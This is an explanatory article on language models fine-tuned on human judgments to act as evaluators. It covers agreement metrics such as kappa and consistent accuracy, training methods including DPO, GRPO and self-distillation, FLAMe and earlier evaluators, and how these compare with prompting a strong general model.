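# Language models fine-tuned on human judgments to act as evaluators: agreement with people, access to weights and the cost of retraining

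## Evaluator models, human judgments and how agreement is measured

An evaluator model, or judge, is a language model that grades or compares the outputs of language models. Developers use evaluators to rank chatbots, to supply the reward signal when they train new models, and to choose which of several candidate answers to show a user. Some evaluators are general-purpose models that follow grading instructions in a prompt. Others are fine-tuned, which means they are trained further on examples of judgments, ideally ones made by people. Fine-tuned evaluators often agree well with people on the kind of task in their training data. But building one requires changing a model's weights, and developers may have to retrain it for a new task, a new rubric or a new generation of models to grade. Researchers disagree about when fine-tuning is worth the effort.

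### Why models grade models

A short program can check a multiple-choice answer but not a travel blog post. Older automatic measures, which count the words a response shares with a reference text, work badly when many different responses would be good. The alternative is to have people judge the responses, which is slow and expensive. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, paid labelers $20 for judging 20 questions and needed 58 of them to collect about 3,000 votes on six chatbots. A developer cannot easily repeat that every week to compare a new version.

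In one example, a user asks for the total price of five science-fiction novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each. One chatbot answers $115 and another $295. OpenAI's GPT-4 acts as the judge and follows a rubric, meaning written criteria for the grade. The rubric tells it to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, explain itself briefly, and then name the winner. GPT-4 wrote that 100 + 90 + 90 makes 295 and declared the second chatbot correct. The right total is $280, which GPT-4 reached when it was given the question on its own, so the wrong answer seems to have misled it. A fluent explanation is therefore not evidence that a verdict is right, and judges need to be checked against an outside source.

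The bookstore case is an example of pairwise evaluation, in which the judge sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one or, in some cases, declares a tie. In pointwise evaluation, the judge sees one response and scores it. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) used a simple pointwise rubric for answers to factual questions: 1 if the answer fully addresses the question, 0.5 if it covers part of it, and 0 if it fails or conflicts with the facts. Both bookstore answers would get 0, but a forced choice between them would not show that both fail. A rubric can also be a checklist. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) describes model judges that grade chatbot replies to users with signs of psychosis on seven criteria, including whether the reply validates a delusion.

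Pairwise evaluation is better at catching small differences, but the number of pairings grows with the square of the number of models, from 15 for six models to 190 for twenty. Pointwise evaluation needs only one grade per response. However, absolute scores tend to shift more than pairwise verdicts when someone replaces the judge.

### Weights, fine-tuning and access

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine its output for a given input. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights of an already trained model, called the base model, by training it further on a smaller set of examples. For an evaluator, each example contains a prompt, one or more responses and the verdict the evaluator should reach, sometimes with a written critique.

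Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. A cheaper method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. For a weight matrix of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which holds about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA might add the product of a 4,096-by-8 matrix and an 8-by-4,096 matrix. These two matrices hold about 65,500 numbers, or 0.4% as many, and only they change during training.

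Both methods require access to the weights. Anyone may download, run and train the weights of an open-weight model within the terms of its licence. The owner of a closed model keeps the weights and sells use of the model as a service. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) point out in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* that the owner of a closed model may retrain or retire it at any time, after which nobody can rerun an earlier comparison.

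### Three kinds of "correct"

Researchers test a judge by comparing its verdicts with labels. They report the result as "accuracy" or "agreement" regardless of which of three quite different sources the labels come from.

Some labels record a person's judgment. A user of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, asked whether 1 + 1 is 11. One response answered 2 and treated the 11 as a joke. The other corrected the user and explained how adding numbers differs from writing them side by side. The recorded preference was for the explanation. No calculation could confirm that choice, since both responses had the sum right. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed the same pair to seven raters in *JudgeProfile*. When two raters both made a choice, they agreed on the better response only 60% of the time, although they agreed every time on the particular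 qualities, such as tone or thoroughness, that the questionnaire asked them to compare.

Other labels come from another model, often GPT-4. They are cheap, and many fine-tuned evaluators were trained on them instead of on human judgments. An evaluator that reproduces GPT-4's verdicts shows that it can imitate GPT-4. Its agreement with people depends on how often GPT-4 agrees with them, and on whether the evaluator and people disagree with GPT-4 on the same cases.

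Finally, a label can come from a verifiable right answer. For *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) took hard questions with known answers, sampled several responses to each from one strong model, and kept the questions that the model answered correctly only some of the time. Each of the 350 pairs contains a correct and an incorrect response from that model, so style does little to show which is correct. The team built the benchmark because crowd workers under time pressure judge difficult proofs and programs poorly, and may favor whichever answer is longer or sounds more plausible.

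Agreement with people can only be measured against human labels. Cao and colleagues ran 21 judges on 17 public datasets and marked where each dataset's labels came from. Their results show how much the choice of labels matters. The table gives the range for one of the strongest judges, Kimi-K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, before any adaptation.

| Origin of the labels | Datasets | Kimi-K3's agreement with them |
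|---|---|---|
| People's preferences | 9 | 59.0% to 76.0% |
| Another model's preferences | 2 | 60.5% and 78.6% |
| The benchmark's own answer, often verifiable | 6 | 73.8% to 94.4% |

Kimi-K3 reached 93.5% on JudgeBench and 64.0% on a large set of Chatbot Arena votes, so treating the JudgeBench score as a measure of agreement with people would overstate that agreement by almost thirty points. Cao and colleagues warn that the division between correctness and preference benchmarks is rough, because people often prefer a response for being correct and some of the benchmarks mix checkable questions with matters of taste. The lower score also doesn't prove that Kimi-K3 judges badly, since voters disagree with each other too.

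### Accuracy and the order of presentation

The simplest measure for pairwise verdicts is accuracy, the share of pairs on which the judge picks the response that the label favors. Random guessing gives 50% if there are no ties.

Many judges favor a response because of its position in the prompt. This fault is well known, but accuracy scores don't reveal it, and it persists in current models. In *CodeHOI* (2026), which compares models at writing code for animations of hands and objects, four recent judges, including Claude Opus 5.5, each compared 120 pairs in both orders. Swapping the order changed between 11.7% and 20% of their preferences.

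Consistent accuracy controls for response order by running every pair twice, with the responses swapped the second time, and counting the pair as correct only if the judge picks the right response both times. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, give the baseline for random guessing as 25%, since a guess must be right twice. If the better response comes first half the time, a judge that always picks the first response has an accuracy of 50% but a consistent accuracy of zero. A score of 55% is therefore close to chance for accuracy but more than double chance for consistent accuracy, and papers do not always make clear which they report.

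### Correlation

Pointwise scores call for other tools. Pearson's correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. For human scores x and judge scores y, with means x̄ and ȳ,

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²].

Pearson's correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation. Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to ranks instead of scores, so only the order of the responses counts. Kendall's correlation takes the number of response pairs that the two raters order alike, subtracts the number they order differently, and divides by the total number of pairs. If a judge ranks four responses as a person does except for swapping two neighbors, the two raters order five of the six pairs alike. Kendall's correlation is then (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67, while Spearman's is 0.80. The two measures are on different scales, so one paper's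 Kendall figure can't be compared with another's Spearman figure.

These correlation measures all ignore a constant error. Suppose a person gives four responses the scores 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a judge gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4. Every correlation is 1, although the two never give the same response the same score. This is harmless when the purpose is to rank models, but not when a fixed score decides whether a response passes. Han and colleagues therefore treat a high correlation as only a first test for a judge.

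### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa measures whether two raters give the same label, after allowing for the matches that luck alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is the rate at which the two raters would match if each kept its overall mix of labels but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

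If a person and a judge model each choose between responses A and B in the same 100 pairs and agree on 80, their observed agreement is 0.80. If each picks A half the time, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.60. If each picks A 90 times, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about −0.11.

| | Both pick A | Person A, judge B | Person B, judge A | Both pick B | Kappa |
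|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each picks A 50 times | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Each picks A 90 times | 80 | 10 | 10 | 0 | −0.11 |

Kappa is negative in the lopsided case because the judge missed all ten comparisons in which the person preferred B, even though it agreed with the person 80% of the time. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) reports a similar problem in practice. Three evaluator models agreed at a high rate on one category of medical annotation but had a low kappa, because nearly all the labels were the same. Safety grading is prone to this problem too, since most replies are harmless, and the psychosis study used kappa for that reason.

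A common convention calls kappa values from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate agreement, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. Kappa depends on the mix of labels as well as the raters' skill, so the same value on two datasets may reflect judging of different quality. For graded scores, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalizes small disagreements less than large ones. Fleiss's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha can be used with more than two raters. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, lists nine measures in common use, including raw agreement, kappa and all three correlations. This variety makes it hard to compare results from different papers.

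### Agreement between people as the yardstick

If two careful people agree on 80% of pairs, a judge should not be expected to agree with each of them on 95%, so agreement between people serves as the yardstick. That agreement varies a great deal between studies. Han and colleagues' annotators, who had a reference answer to compare with and had passed a trial of 350 tasks, had an average kappa of 0.801 with each other. In *NormasTCU* (2026), a study of relevance grading for a Brazilian Portuguese search collection, people reached 0.55 to 0.73 with each other, and most pairings of a model with a person were between 0.41 and 0.60. A judge with a kappa of 0.60 would be within the human range in the Brazilian study but far below the human average in Han and colleagues' study.

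The level of human agreement against which evaluator models are measured also varies within a single task. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) found that people agreed most about whether an answer was complete and least about whether it stayed within scope. An average across such qualities can hide the fact that an evaluator does well only on the one that is easy to judge.

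A judge model sometimes agrees with people more often than they agree with each other. This is partly arithmetic, since a judge can score higher without having better taste than people if its votes lack their individual noise. Zheng and colleagues give the example of three people who vote A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs agrees, so agreement between people is 1/3, while a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people, or 2/3. Similarly, if nine people in ten prefer A, two people drawn at random agree 82% of the time, while a judge that always picks A agrees with a random person 90% of the time.

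Scoring a judge against a consensus, such as a majority vote or an average, widens the gap. Where a dataset included several people's individual judgments, Bavaresco and colleagues estimated an upper bound from how well single raters agreed with the pooled human label. The bound was 0.65 for grades of generated recipes, but GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, reached a correlation of 0.78. On most of the other datasets with a bound, the judges scored well below it.

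Averaging can also make model judges look better than they are, because averages are steadier than individual scores. In *M-GATE* (2026), a test of translation and grammar, the mean score of three model judges correlated with the mean score of three people at 0.78. Individual people correlated with each other at about 0.71, so *M-GATE* treats the panel of judges as at least as good. But the judges fall short of the correlation expected between two separate panels of three such people, which is about 0.88 by the Spearman–Brown formula, a standard way to predict the reliability of an average.

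Noisy labels can also make a weak judge look better. When two people disagree about a pair, any verdict matches one of them, so even a judge that guesses agrees with them at least as well as they agree with each other. *Beyond correlation* (2024) therefore recommends reporting results separately for items where people agree and items where they disagree. Judges that followed the human majority should match it almost perfectly where people are unanimous, but the judges in that study did not. Even good agreement on unanimous items may reflect a bias that people and models share, for example toward long answers, as Bavaresco and colleagues point out.

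### Three positions

All sides agree that a judge model needs some check against human judgments, but they disagree about what to do when it falls short. One approach is to fine-tune an open-weight model on human judgments, so that its weights encode the standard people apply. Another is to prompt a strong general model, on the view that it already judges about as well as people do and that its successors will improve without the user training anything. A third, post-hoc calibration, leaves the judge's weights alone and learns a correction to its scores from a modest number of human grades. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) favors this approach because it keeps some of the value of human labels without the burden of fine-tuning.

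## The case for training an evaluator on human judgments

Supporters of training argue that a model learns how people grade by seeing many of their grades. Vu, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Autoraters*, call training on human judgments crucial for aligning a judge with human preferences. They expected a large and varied collection of judgments to teach general patterns, so that any one careless label would do little harm.

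The alternative to training is to put the human judgments in the prompt. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a study of how AI agents handle private information, compares both uses of the same annotations. The prompted judge is given people's annotations of two earlier responses to a request when it compares new responses to that request. The trained judge learned from the annotations of every request in the training set and is given none of them when it grades, so it can apply what it learned to a request that nobody has annotated.

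A small trained judge is also cheap to run. Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023), in *JudgeLM*, used a judge with 7 billion parameters (7B) to grade 5,000 pairs of responses on eight Nvidia A100 processors. This took three minutes when the judge wrote no reasons, or about 0.3 seconds of one processor's time per pair, and 50 minutes when it did. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Prometheus*, estimated that using GPT-4 to compare a range of models on 1,000 test items could cost over $2,000 at the prices of the time. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), which tests judges that try out websites before comparing them, makes the same case for current models. With enough examples from the task at hand, a trained judge can be more accurate and cheaper to run than an off-the-shelf one, although many teams lack the data or computing power to train it.

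Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) stress privacy in *PandaLM*, since a company that runs its own judge does not have to send its data to another company's servers. Fixed weights also make results repeatable, which closed models do not guarantee. Kim and colleagues also object to letting a for-profit company control the evaluator that academic researchers use.

Privacy and repeatability come from holding the weights, though, not from training them, so a prompted open-weight model offers both. In 2023 that was hardly an option, because open models judged badly without training. Zhu and colleagues found that Vicuna-13B, one of their base models, could not produce a pair of scores for 77% of the test questions. Now that strong open-weight models such as Kimi-K3 exist, the case for training depends mostly on accuracy and running costs.

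### Collecting judgments and writing them as text

Building an evaluator starts with human judgments, which may come from published datasets, hired graders or users' votes, and these data need cleaning. In *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) used HelpSteer3-Preference, a public set of human preferences with written reasons. About 35% of the rows they selected were exact duplicates. After they removed these, 918 of 1,553 validation examples still matched an example in the training data, so a judge could have scored well on them from memory.

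Pairwise data also need balancing, or the judge may learn to favor whichever response appears in a particular position. Zhu and colleagues added a copy of each training pair with the responses in reverse order and the label changed to match. As a result, the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the responses were swapped rose from 73.5% to 78.9% in a trial with 3,500 examples. Agreement with the labels rose by less than a percentage point.

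The team then writes each judgment as text. Vu and colleagues divide the text into instructions, context and evaluation. In one of their examples, the instructions are to decide whether a news article supports everything in a summary, and to answer yes or no with an explanation. The context is the article, about a London council's plan to sell a Henry Moore sculpture after budget cuts, and the summary, which describes the sculpture as a woman sitting on a concrete plinth. The evaluation is "No", with the explanation that the article does not mention the plinth. In training, the model receives the instructions and context and learns to produce the evaluation.

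Teams differ on whether to include the rubric in the evaluator's input. Kim and colleagues put a rubric and a reference answer into every input, so that users could later supply their own rubrics. When they trained a 7B version without the reference answer, its correlation with GPT-4's scores on new rubrics fell from 0.85 to 0.63. Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment*, wrote 332 criteria for 58 kinds of request, but left them out of their judge's input because early versions that were given the criteria often just paraphrased them. Their judge had to learn the criteria from the sample judgments instead. This shortens the prompt, but the standard is then fixed in the weights, so someone who wants a different standard may have to retrain the judge.

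The order of the output also matters. The template in *Training an LLM-as-a-Judge Model* (2025) puts the verdict first, then a score from 1 to 5 for each response, then the reasons. In *J1* (2025), the judge ends with its verdict, in a fixed format that a program can read. If the verdict comes first, a user can stop the model early and save time, but the reasons can influence the verdict only if they come before it. Zhu and colleagues tried both orders and found almost no difference in agreement (75.9% with scores first, 75.5% with reasons first), but the judge that gave its reasons first favored the first response less.

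### Learning from the human verdict

The simplest way to train on these texts is supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of the human verdict given the input. If x is the input and y the target text, made up of tokens (words or pieces of words) y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss to be minimized is

L = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where π is the probability that the model gives to the next token. Only the target counts toward the loss, so the model doesn't learn to write articles about sculptures.

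If the untrained model gives "No" a probability of 0.20 in the Moore example, that token adds −log 0.20, or 1.61, to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.80, the token adds only 0.22. The tokens of the explanation count in the same way, and there are many more of them than in the verdict. Most of the loss may therefore come from the wording of the explanation, and training penalizes even a sound explanation if its wording differs from the training example.

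A scalar reward model avoids this by giving each response a single number, r, and writing no text. The usual loss for a pair in which people preferred response A to response B is the Bradley–Terry loss,

L = −log σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. With scores of 1.2 and 0.2, the model gives the human choice a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* trains its reward model this way. Such a model is fast, but it can't tell a user why one response won.

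### Learning from good and bad critiques

Supervised fine-tuning shows the model what to write and never what to avoid. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses both. The developer has the model write several critiques of the same item and sorts them by whether the verdict matches the human label. In the Moore example, a good critique (y⁺) might note that the article never mentions a plinth and conclude "No". A bad one (y⁻) might observe that the council does plan to sell the sculpture and conclude "Yes". The loss is

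L = −log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − log(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)) ] ),

where π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage and β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes from that copy.

At the start the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1, the bracket is zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the good critique and halves that of the bad one, the bracket becomes log 2 − log 0.5, or 1.39. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.63. Training can keep lowering the loss by further raising the probability of the good critique relative to that of the bad one.

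The human label determines only which critique counts as good. A critique that reaches "No" for a bad reason counts the same as one that reaches it for a good reason, unless somebody also checks the reasoning. Vu and colleagues used only supervised training and called DPO a promising direction for later work.

### Rewarding the right verdict

Reinforcement learning drops the fixed critiques. The model writes new ones throughout training and receives a reward for each. Hong and colleagues describe the dominant version, in which the reward R depends only on the verdict c and the human label c*:

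R = 1 if c = c*, and 0 otherwise.

In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common algorithm, the model makes several attempts at the same item, and the algorithm compares each reward with the group's average. Suppose four attempts at the Moore example end in "No", "No", "No" and "Yes". The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct attempt an advantage of 0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. Training then makes every token of the correct attempts more likely and every token of the wrong attempt less likely. If all four attempts end in "No", every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the item.

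One of the three correct attempts might have reached "No" for the false reason that the council has no plans to sell. It would still earn the full reward, because the calculation doesn't use the human explanation about the plinth.

Hong and colleagues argued in September 2026 that a reward based only on the verdict wastes such written reasons. They distinguished between choosing criteria and applying them. In mathematics the criterion is obvious, and the reward trains the judge to check the work carefully. In open-ended conversation, the verdict often depends on which qualities the judge considers and how it weighs them. A judge can carefully apply the wrong criterion and pick the wrong response, and the reward does not show where it went wrong.

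In 2023, Wang and colleagues trained one judge on verdicts alone and another on verdicts with reasons and a reference response. The first agreed with people on 47.3% of test pairs, the second on 59.3%. This is some evidence that reasons help, but both judges learned from GPT-3.5's output, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the reasons from that of the reference response.

To use human reasons, Hong and colleagues turned to self-distillation, in which one model serves as both student and teacher. The student writes a judgment without seeing the human's reason, z. The teacher is the same model with z added to its prompt. At each of the T tokens in the student's text, training moves the student's probabilities for the next token toward the teacher's:

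L = (1/T) Σₜ KL( π(· | sₜ) ‖ π(· | sₜ, z) ).

Here sₜ is the input plus everything the student has written so far, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. In one case, the student gave a probability of 0.83 to naming originality as a criterion for judging a story. The human had stressed factually verifiable details in their reason, and the teacher shifted probability toward words such as "correctness" and "fidelity". Text that named or defined criteria made up 16.7% of the tokens in the sample but 44.4% of the total divergence. The method therefore concentrates on the choice of criteria, which a reward based only on the verdict neglects.

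Hong and colleagues' final version drops the 70% of tokens at which the human's reason narrows the teacher's options most. They interpret this narrowing as a push to memorize one phrase. That explanation is a guess, but dropping those tokens worked better than dropping tokens at random.

### FLAMe, a test of human labels on a large scale

FLAMe, a family of evaluators that Vu and colleagues built at Google in 2024, is the clearest test of training an evaluator on human judgments. Its training data contains 5.3 million human judgments from 102 tasks, all taken from public datasets with permissive licenses. The team excluded labels written by models such as GPT-4 because those labels might be wrong, and because the owners of closed models forbid customers to use the models' output to build competitors.

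More than half of the collection is ordinary pairwise and pointwise grading. The rest includes yes-or-no questions, like the one about the sculpture, and requests to explain a preference. Some of the data are not strictly human judgments. For programming tasks, the team paired correct programs with faulty ones, and it added some ordinary instructions with human-written answers to preserve the model's general abilities.

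The base model was PaLM-2-24B, a Google model with 24 billion parameters that had already been trained to follow instructions. Its weights are not public, so outsiders can't repeat the training exactly. The team used supervised fine-tuning for 30,000 steps of 32 examples each, or about 960,000 examples, well short of the full collection. They trained a second version, FLAMe-RM, for 50 further steps of eight examples each, or about 400 examples, on an equal mix of four datasets already in the collection.

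The main test was RewardBench, a benchmark that combines 23 datasets of paired responses. PaLM-2-24B scored 62.9% before the training and 86.0% after, and the extra 50 steps raised its score to 87.8%. GPT-4-0125, the January 2024 version of GPT-4, scored 85.9%.

| RewardBench category | PaLM-2-24B | FLAMe | FLAMe-RM | GPT-4-0125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 89.9% | 94.7% | 92.2% | 95.3% |
| Chat Hard | 61.2% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 74.3% |
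| Safety | 55.3% | 88.5% | 89.6% | 87.2% |
| Reasoning | 45.2% | 94.7% | 93.8% | 86.9% |
| Average | 62.9% | 86.0% | 87.8% | 85.9% |

Almost 90% of FLAMe's gain over its base model came from the Safety and Reasoning categories. Reasoning covers mathematics and programming, where each pair has one right solution and one wrong one, and FLAMe had been trained on pairs of that kind. The gain may therefore come more from learning to recognize errors than from learning people's taste. On Chat Hard, FLAMe gained only five points and stayed well behind GPT-4-0125 until the extra 50 training steps.

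Other models scored higher than FLAMe-RM on the July 2024 leaderboard, including Gemini-1.5-Pro, a prompted Google model, at 88.1%, and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a much larger reward model from Nvidia, at 92.2%.

Vu and colleagues compared their FLAMe evaluators with six prompted models on RewardBench and 11 other benchmarks. The prompted models included GPT-4-0125, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. A FLAMe model came first on eight of the 12 benchmarks. The largest lead, 69.9% to 57.5%, was on a test of which continuation of a text people preferred. One of the eight wins was on HelpSteer, whose tasks were in the training data. The test on summaries used new tasks, but FLAMe had trained on other ratings from the same dataset.

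The prompted models scored higher on the other four. The best of them led 72.7% to 69.5% on literary translation, 77.0% to 74.2% on long-form answers, 50.6% to 48.3% on paraphrases, and 94.6% to 91.4% on HHH, a set of human judgments about helpful, honest and harmless answers. Vu and colleagues suggest that the owners of the closed models may have optimized them for some of these abilities.

The count of eight uses the best of three FLAMe versions on each benchmark. FLAMe itself led on five benchmarks, and FLAMe-RM led on six and tied on a seventh. For the third version, FLAMe-Opt-RM, the team chose the mix of training tasks by measuring how each affected RewardBench scores, so its 87.0% there is not a result on unseen data. Some leads are also too small to mean much. Outside RewardBench, the team sampled at most 256 items per task, so a score near 50% on a single task has a standard error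 of at least three points. FLAMe-RM's lead on poetry, 57.5% to 56.9%, is much smaller than that.

FLAMe also did well on CoBBLEr, a test of six biases in judges. Lower scores are better.

| Possible bias | FLAMe | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Favoring a position | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Reacting to the names of the models being graded | 0.09 | 0.79 |
| Favoring a certain length | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Favoring its own output | 0.38 | 0.78 |
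| Following a claim that most people prefer one response | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Reacting to irrelevant remarks | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.13 | 0.31 |

Vu and colleagues write that FLAMe matched or beat GPT-4 on all six, but their figures show that GPT-4 was better at resisting claims about majority opinion. They also took GPT-4's scores from a 2023 study instead of testing a newer version. The results support the narrower claim that FLAMe was much less sensitive than the 2023 GPT-4 to the order of the responses and the names of their authors.

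In another experiment, FLAMe chose among ten programs that a small model had written for each problem in a Python test. The share of problems solved rose from 21.2% to 31.1%. A perfect judge would have reached 46.9%.

FLAMe shows that training on human labels can make a model a much better judge. The team did not train PaLM-2-24B on a similar collection of labels from another model, so it is unclear whether the labels had to come from people.

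### The evaluators of 2023

Most of the best-known fine-tuned evaluators learned from another model. Four released in 2023 were trained mostly or entirely on labels from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The table compares them with FLAMe and gives GPT-4's result on the same test. The last two columns show agreement with people.

| Evaluator and source | Base model | Training labels | Format | Evaluator | GPT-4 |
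|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandaLM, Wang and colleagues | LLaMA 7B and Llama 2 70B | 300,000 from GPT-3.5 | Pairwise, with a reason and a reference response | 59.3% (7B), 66.9% (70B) | 66.5% |
| JudgeLM, Zhu and colleagues | Vicuna, 7B to 33B | 100,000 from GPT-4 | Pairwise, with two scores and optional reasons | 75.2% (33B) | 66.5% |
| Auto-J, Li and colleagues | Llama 2 Chat 13B | 4,396 from GPT-4, partly filtered by human labels | Pairwise or pointwise, with a critique | 55.0% | 62.3% |
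| Prometheus, Kim and colleagues | Llama 2 Chat 13B | 100,000 from GPT-4 | Pointwise, 1 to 5, with a rubric and a reference answer | r = 0.897 | r = 0.882 |
| FLAMe, Vu and colleagues | PaLM-2-24B | 5.3 million from people | Pairwise, pointwise, classification and free text | 91.4% (HHH) | 94.6% (HHH) |

PandaLM and JudgeLM share a test set of 999 pairs, but the other rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the evaluators. The percentages for PandaLM, JudgeLM and Auto-J look low partly because a tie was a possible verdict, so random guessing would score nearer 33% than 50%.

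JudgeLM is better known for its agreement with GPT-4, which supplied its training labels. Zhu and colleagues report that this agreement is over 90%. They say it surpasses agreement between people, for which they cite 82%, but that figure comes from a different set of responses. JudgeLM's best reported agreement with human labels on PandaLM's test was 75.2%.

Even so, that was almost nine points above the figure for its teacher, GPT-4, which Zhu and colleagues took from the PandaLM paper. The larger PandaLM also beat its teacher, GPT-3.5, by 66.9% to 63.0%, possibly because both teams worked to remove their teachers' faults from the training data. Wang and colleagues discarded every GPT-3.5 verdict that changed when they swapped the order of the responses. A judge trained on a model's labels can therefore agree with people more often than that model does, which weakens the argument that only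 human labels will do.

Prometheus's correlation of 0.897 was measured on 45 items, none of them about programming or mathematics, and Prometheus had a rubric and a reference answer for each. On a larger set of human votes about chatbot answers, without reference answers, Prometheus picked the human choice 57.7% of the time and GPT-4 63.9%. Kim and colleagues also tested a Stanford reward model trained directly on people's preferences, which picked the human choice only 44.8% of the time. Prometheus and the reward model had different base models, and Kim and colleagues warn that the conditions were not quite equal, but the result suggests that training on human labels doesn't guarantee a better judge.

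Auto-J is a mixed case because GPT-4 wrote the pairwise judgments it was trained on, but human labels determined which ones were kept. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge pairs of responses that people had already labeled, and kept the 3,436 judgments that matched the human label. They also added 960 critiques of single responses, which had no such check.

All these results are dated, because the evaluators' base models and the version of GPT-4 they were compared with are now obsolete. The 2023 evaluators also did less well in later tests on unfamiliar tasks.

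### Newer evaluators trained on human labels

Recent work uses stronger base models and far fewer labels than FLAMe. *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started from 20,000 human votes on Chatbot Arena and had a panel of strong models discuss each pair of responses. For example, one user had asked how long 20 shirts take to dry in the sun if five take four hours, and both responses said 16 hours. One panelist preferred the clearer response, but another pointed out that shirts dry side by side, so the answer is four hours and both responses were wrong. The panel settled on a tie.

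Qian and colleagues kept a discussion only if its verdict matched the human vote, which left about 8,500 of the 20,000 pairs. They then trained Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to write such discussions by itself. Their filter has the same drawback as the one behind Auto-J, because it removes the cases where people and models disagree, and those are the cases where a model can learn the most from human labels. It also removes careless votes, but it can't distinguish them from informative disagreements.

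Reinforcement learning followed this supervised stage, with a reward in four parts: the correctness of the verdict, the format, the quality of the discussion and whether having a discussion helped. The part on discussion gives the heaviest penalty when discussion changes a correct majority's verdict to a wrong one. Each part's weight rises when the model falls short on it and drops once the model has mastered it.

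The resulting judge scored 74.5% on an extended JudgeBench of 620 pairs. The best of 12 other models, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, scored 67.1%. The judge's consistent accuracy was 68.0%. On PPE, a set of 16,038 human preferences, it led the Llama model by less, 45.6% to 42.9%. The judge was trained on human votes, but its lead was larger on JudgeBench, where the questions have verifiable answers. Extra LoRA training on 200 to 500 labeled examples per benchmark raised its scores to 77.9% on JudgeBench and 46.7% on PPE. However, none of the 12 other models was a leading model of 2026, and Kimi-K3 scored far higher on the original JudgeBench without any adaptation.

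Hong and colleagues trained another Alibaba model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on human preferences and the one or two sentences people wrote to explain them. They compared self-distillation with a verdict-only reward on two benchmarks not used in training. Self-distillation raised accuracy on chat from 74.1% to 80.5% and on factuality from 71.8% to 79.2%. The verdict-only reward did better on one of two mathematics tests (87.4% against 84.2%), which fits the view that such a reward works well where the criterion is obvious.

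The two judges also picked the best of eight pieces of creative writing in knockout rounds. The self-distilled judge's picks beat reference responses 63.2% of the time, compared with 55.6% for the other judge's picks. Claude Sonnet 5 decided which responses won, so the result shows that the self-distilled judge agrees more closely with another model, but not necessarily with people.

Some researchers now want to benefit from human labels without changing the model's weights. *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) trains only a short series of numerical vectors, which the model reads along with the prompt. The vectors take up little storage, but the method still requires access to the model's internals.

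How much training adds also depends on the prompted model it is compared with. Hong and colleagues' best judge averaged 82.5% over their two benchmarks, while Claude Sonnet 4, a general model from May 2025 that they only prompted, averaged 84.5%.

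## The case for prompting a strong general model, and how the two compare

Companies usually train a chatbot on people's preferences before releasing it. Zheng and colleagues give this as a reason to expect a strong general model to judge responses much as people do. If they are right, fine-tuning an evaluator on human judgments largely repeats training the company has already done, often with less data and a weaker base model.

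A prompted judge is also much quicker to change. A team that decides to penalize replies recommending drug doses can add a sentence to the prompt and regrade its whole test set the same day, without collecting new labels. When a better general model comes out, the user only has to change which model the program calls. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* trains its own reward model but still describes access to the newest abilities as a key benefit of off-the-shelf judges.

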